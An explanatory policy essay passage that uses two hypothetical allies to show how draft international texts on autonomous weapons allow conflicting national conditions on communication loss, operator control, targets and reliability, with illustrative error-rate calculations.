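Suppose two allies, Northland and Southland, buy the same drone. It searches an area for vehicles or people and attacks them without further orders. Both countries conduct a legal review, and both follow the Geneva elements in good faith. They could still write these conditions:

| Issue | Northland | Southland | Why both fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link fails | The drone must break off at once | The drone must continue its search and destroy itself after 30 minutes | The December draft accepts timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |
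| Operator's role | Must approve each attack on live video | Must not transmit after launch, so that the enemy cannot locate the operator | Türkiye's reading of control does not require it to be constant and direct |
| Vehicles | Tanks and missile launchers only | Also lorries that carry ammunition | The July draft has no limit to objectives that are military by nature |
| People | Never | Armed people in a marked area | The July draft has no ban on targeting people |

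Northland and Southland each require what the other forbids in their conditions on the radio link and on the operator. A Southland operator who followed Northland's rule and transmitted throughout the attack would breach Southland's approval.

The reliability standard could differ just as widely. The July draft called for functions that are "adequately" predictable and reliable. Northland might take this to mean that the drone wrongly selects at most 0.1% of the civilian lorries it meets, while Southland accepts 1%. With 95% confidence, Northland needs about 3,000 clean trials and Southland 300. In an area with 200 civilian lorries, a drone exactly at each limit would give:

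$$\text{Northland: } 200 \times 0.001 = 0.2 \qquad \text{Southland: } 200 \times 0.01 = 2$$

These are the expected numbers of wrongly selected lorries. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18% for Northland and 87% for Southland.

Neither country has complete freedom. The prohibition on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit would rule out Southland's 30-minute search in a busy town, because civilians could walk into the area and no one could call the drone back. The same search might be lawful over empty desert. The strongest defence of the flexible wording is that the two countries may expect to use the drone in different places, for example Northland near villages and Southland at sea.

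The defence fails if the two armies fight in the same valley. A farmer there would be safer on Northland's side of the river, even though both governments joined the same consensus, bought the same machine and passed it through a legal review.

Changing every "should" to "must" would not remove any rows from the table, since both countries already follow the text. The ICRC's two additions, a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, would remove two rows, because Southland would have to delete its conditions on armed people and ammunition lorries. Resolving the disagreement about the operator would require a more specific duty of human control than any government proposed to accept in November, such as a requirement that a person approve every attack within a certain distance of houses.

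Allies can settle some of this without waiting for a treaty. The December draft encouraged states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Northland and Southland could compare their conditions in confidence before a joint operation and apply the stricter one wherever the two are compatible. They would have to choose between their conditions on the radio link, because a drone cannot both break off and continue. It would be better for their lawyers to find this conflict before the operation begins.
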